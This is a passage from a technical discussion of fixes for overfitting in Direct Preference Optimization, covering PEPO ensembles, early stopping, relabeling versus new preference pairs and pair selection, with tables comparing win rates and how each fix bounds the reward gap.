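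Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the dataset covers well, while comparable bounds for DPO require coverage of every policy. The proof assumes finite lists of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses. For text, that number is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

The experiments with PEPO are more persuasive. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, whereas PEPO's levelled off once it combined two or three models. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates at each method's best epoch, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

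| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

PEPO is slower at generating text because it runs every model, and it doesn't produce one set of weights that a developer could train further. Splitting the data into too many parts also hurt performance, since each model was trained on too little of it.

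### Early stopping

Stopping early leaves every gap finite without changing the loss or collecting more labels. For example, stopping at a gap of 1.39 on a single pair gives the same result as a ridge penalty with λ = 0.14. But the step count and learning rate then determine how far the policy moves, so β still doesn't control that distance as the KL penalty should.

Choosing when to stop training is difficult because the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide. Chen and colleagues' results suggested this, and Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate. A developer therefore has to judge the model's outputs at many checkpoints, which takes more work than computing a loss.

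There is also no standard point at which to stop training. Win rates peaked after a few epochs in Barla and colleagues' runs, but a quarter of the way through the first epoch in Rafailov and colleagues' weakly regularized summarization runs.

### More labels or more pairs

A developer with a fixed labeling budget can relabel old pairs or label new ones. Relabeling makes a pair's reward gap finite if annotators disagree, and it also reduces the chance that the majority label favors the less popular response. If annotators prefer one response with probability p\* = 0.8, a single label favors the other response 20% of the time, while a majority of five labels does so only 6% of the time.

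New pairs may still teach the model more than repeated labels. If label errors average out across pairs, the earlier factor of (1 − 2ε)² makes 10,000 pairs with one label each worth about 3,600 error-free pairs. With the same budget, 2,000 pairs with five labels each are worth about 1,560 if only the majority label is kept. Training on the observed label frequencies instead would recover most of the difference, but the dataset would still cover fewer prompts. The calculation assumes that the model learns general rules across pairs instead of memorizing each one.

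A third option is to compare more of the responses to the same prompt. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) generate a large pool of responses for each prompt and choose the most informative pairs for annotators to compare, because generating responses costs much less than labeling them. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the RLHF optimum, and show that the choice of pairs affects both bounds through a single matrix that measures how precisely the labels determine the model's parameters. In tests on movie reviews and dialogue, their method needed fewer labels than common selection rules.

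Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p\*(1 − p\*). Other things being equal, a label on an evenly split pair carries about 25 times as much information as one on a pair with p\* = 0.99. Relabeling pairs on which annotators nearly always agree is therefore wasteful, even though their gaps are the most likely to diverge.

Suppose a developer can collect six labels. Using them on six pairs, each from a different prompt, makes the optimal gap infinite for every pair. Using all six on one pair with p\* = 0.5 gives a finite gap 97% of the time, but provides information about only two responses. Using one label for each of the six pairs among four equally good responses to one prompt gives a finite fit 37.5% of the time and provides some information about all four. Han and colleagues do not test relabeling against new pairs directly, and their theory doesn't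 address divergence because it assumes a bounded set of parameters.

### Why a successful fix does not identify the cause

IPO both changes the objective and bounds the target gap. If it produces better text than DPO, either change could be responsible, or IPO could be doing better because it moves the policy less at the same β. The result would fit both main explanations, because IPO's bounded target handles both preferences that are certain and pairs that were labeled only once.

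Experiments on other fixes show that such an inference can be misleading. Robust DPO removes the lower limit on the loss and still scored higher than DPO. Distillation from one reward model gives finite gaps, yet it only tied with DPO on ordinary dialogue data. PEPO levels off where DPO declines, but combining several models could prevent the decline whether it came from misleading labels or from unlabeled text.

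The final table sets each fix against the problem that each explanation emphasizes. The column for certain preferences assumes unlimited labels, all in agreement.

| Fix | Single labels: is the gap finite with one label? | Bradley–Terry: is the gap finite when p\* = 1? | Undetermined policy: does it constrain unlabeled text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Yes, 0.5 | Yes, 0.5 | No |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Yes, 2.20 | Yes, 2.20 | No |
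| Robust DPO | No, and the loss has no lower bound | No | No |
| Iterative data smoothing | Yes, depending on step sizes | Yes, but it grows with the number of labels | Only through the KL penalty in reinforcement learning |
| Reward distillation | Yes, if the rewards are finite | Yes, if the rewards are finite | Only if the scored pairs include it |
| Pessimistic distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the reference policy produces it |
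| Chi-squared optimization | Only with clipping | Only with clipping | Weakly |
| DPO with supervised training | No | No | Partly, by supporting preferred responses |
| POWER-DL | Depends on the baseline policy and label updates | Depends on the baseline policy and label updates | Partly, by supporting baseline responses |
| PEPO | Only with a separate limit on the gap | Only with a separate limit on the gap | Partly, where its models disagree |
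| Early stopping | Yes, at the stopping point | Yes, at the stopping point | Only by limiting all movement |
| More labels per pair | Once annotators disagree | No | No |
| New pairs, one label each | No, if they share no responses | No | Only for the newly labeled responses |
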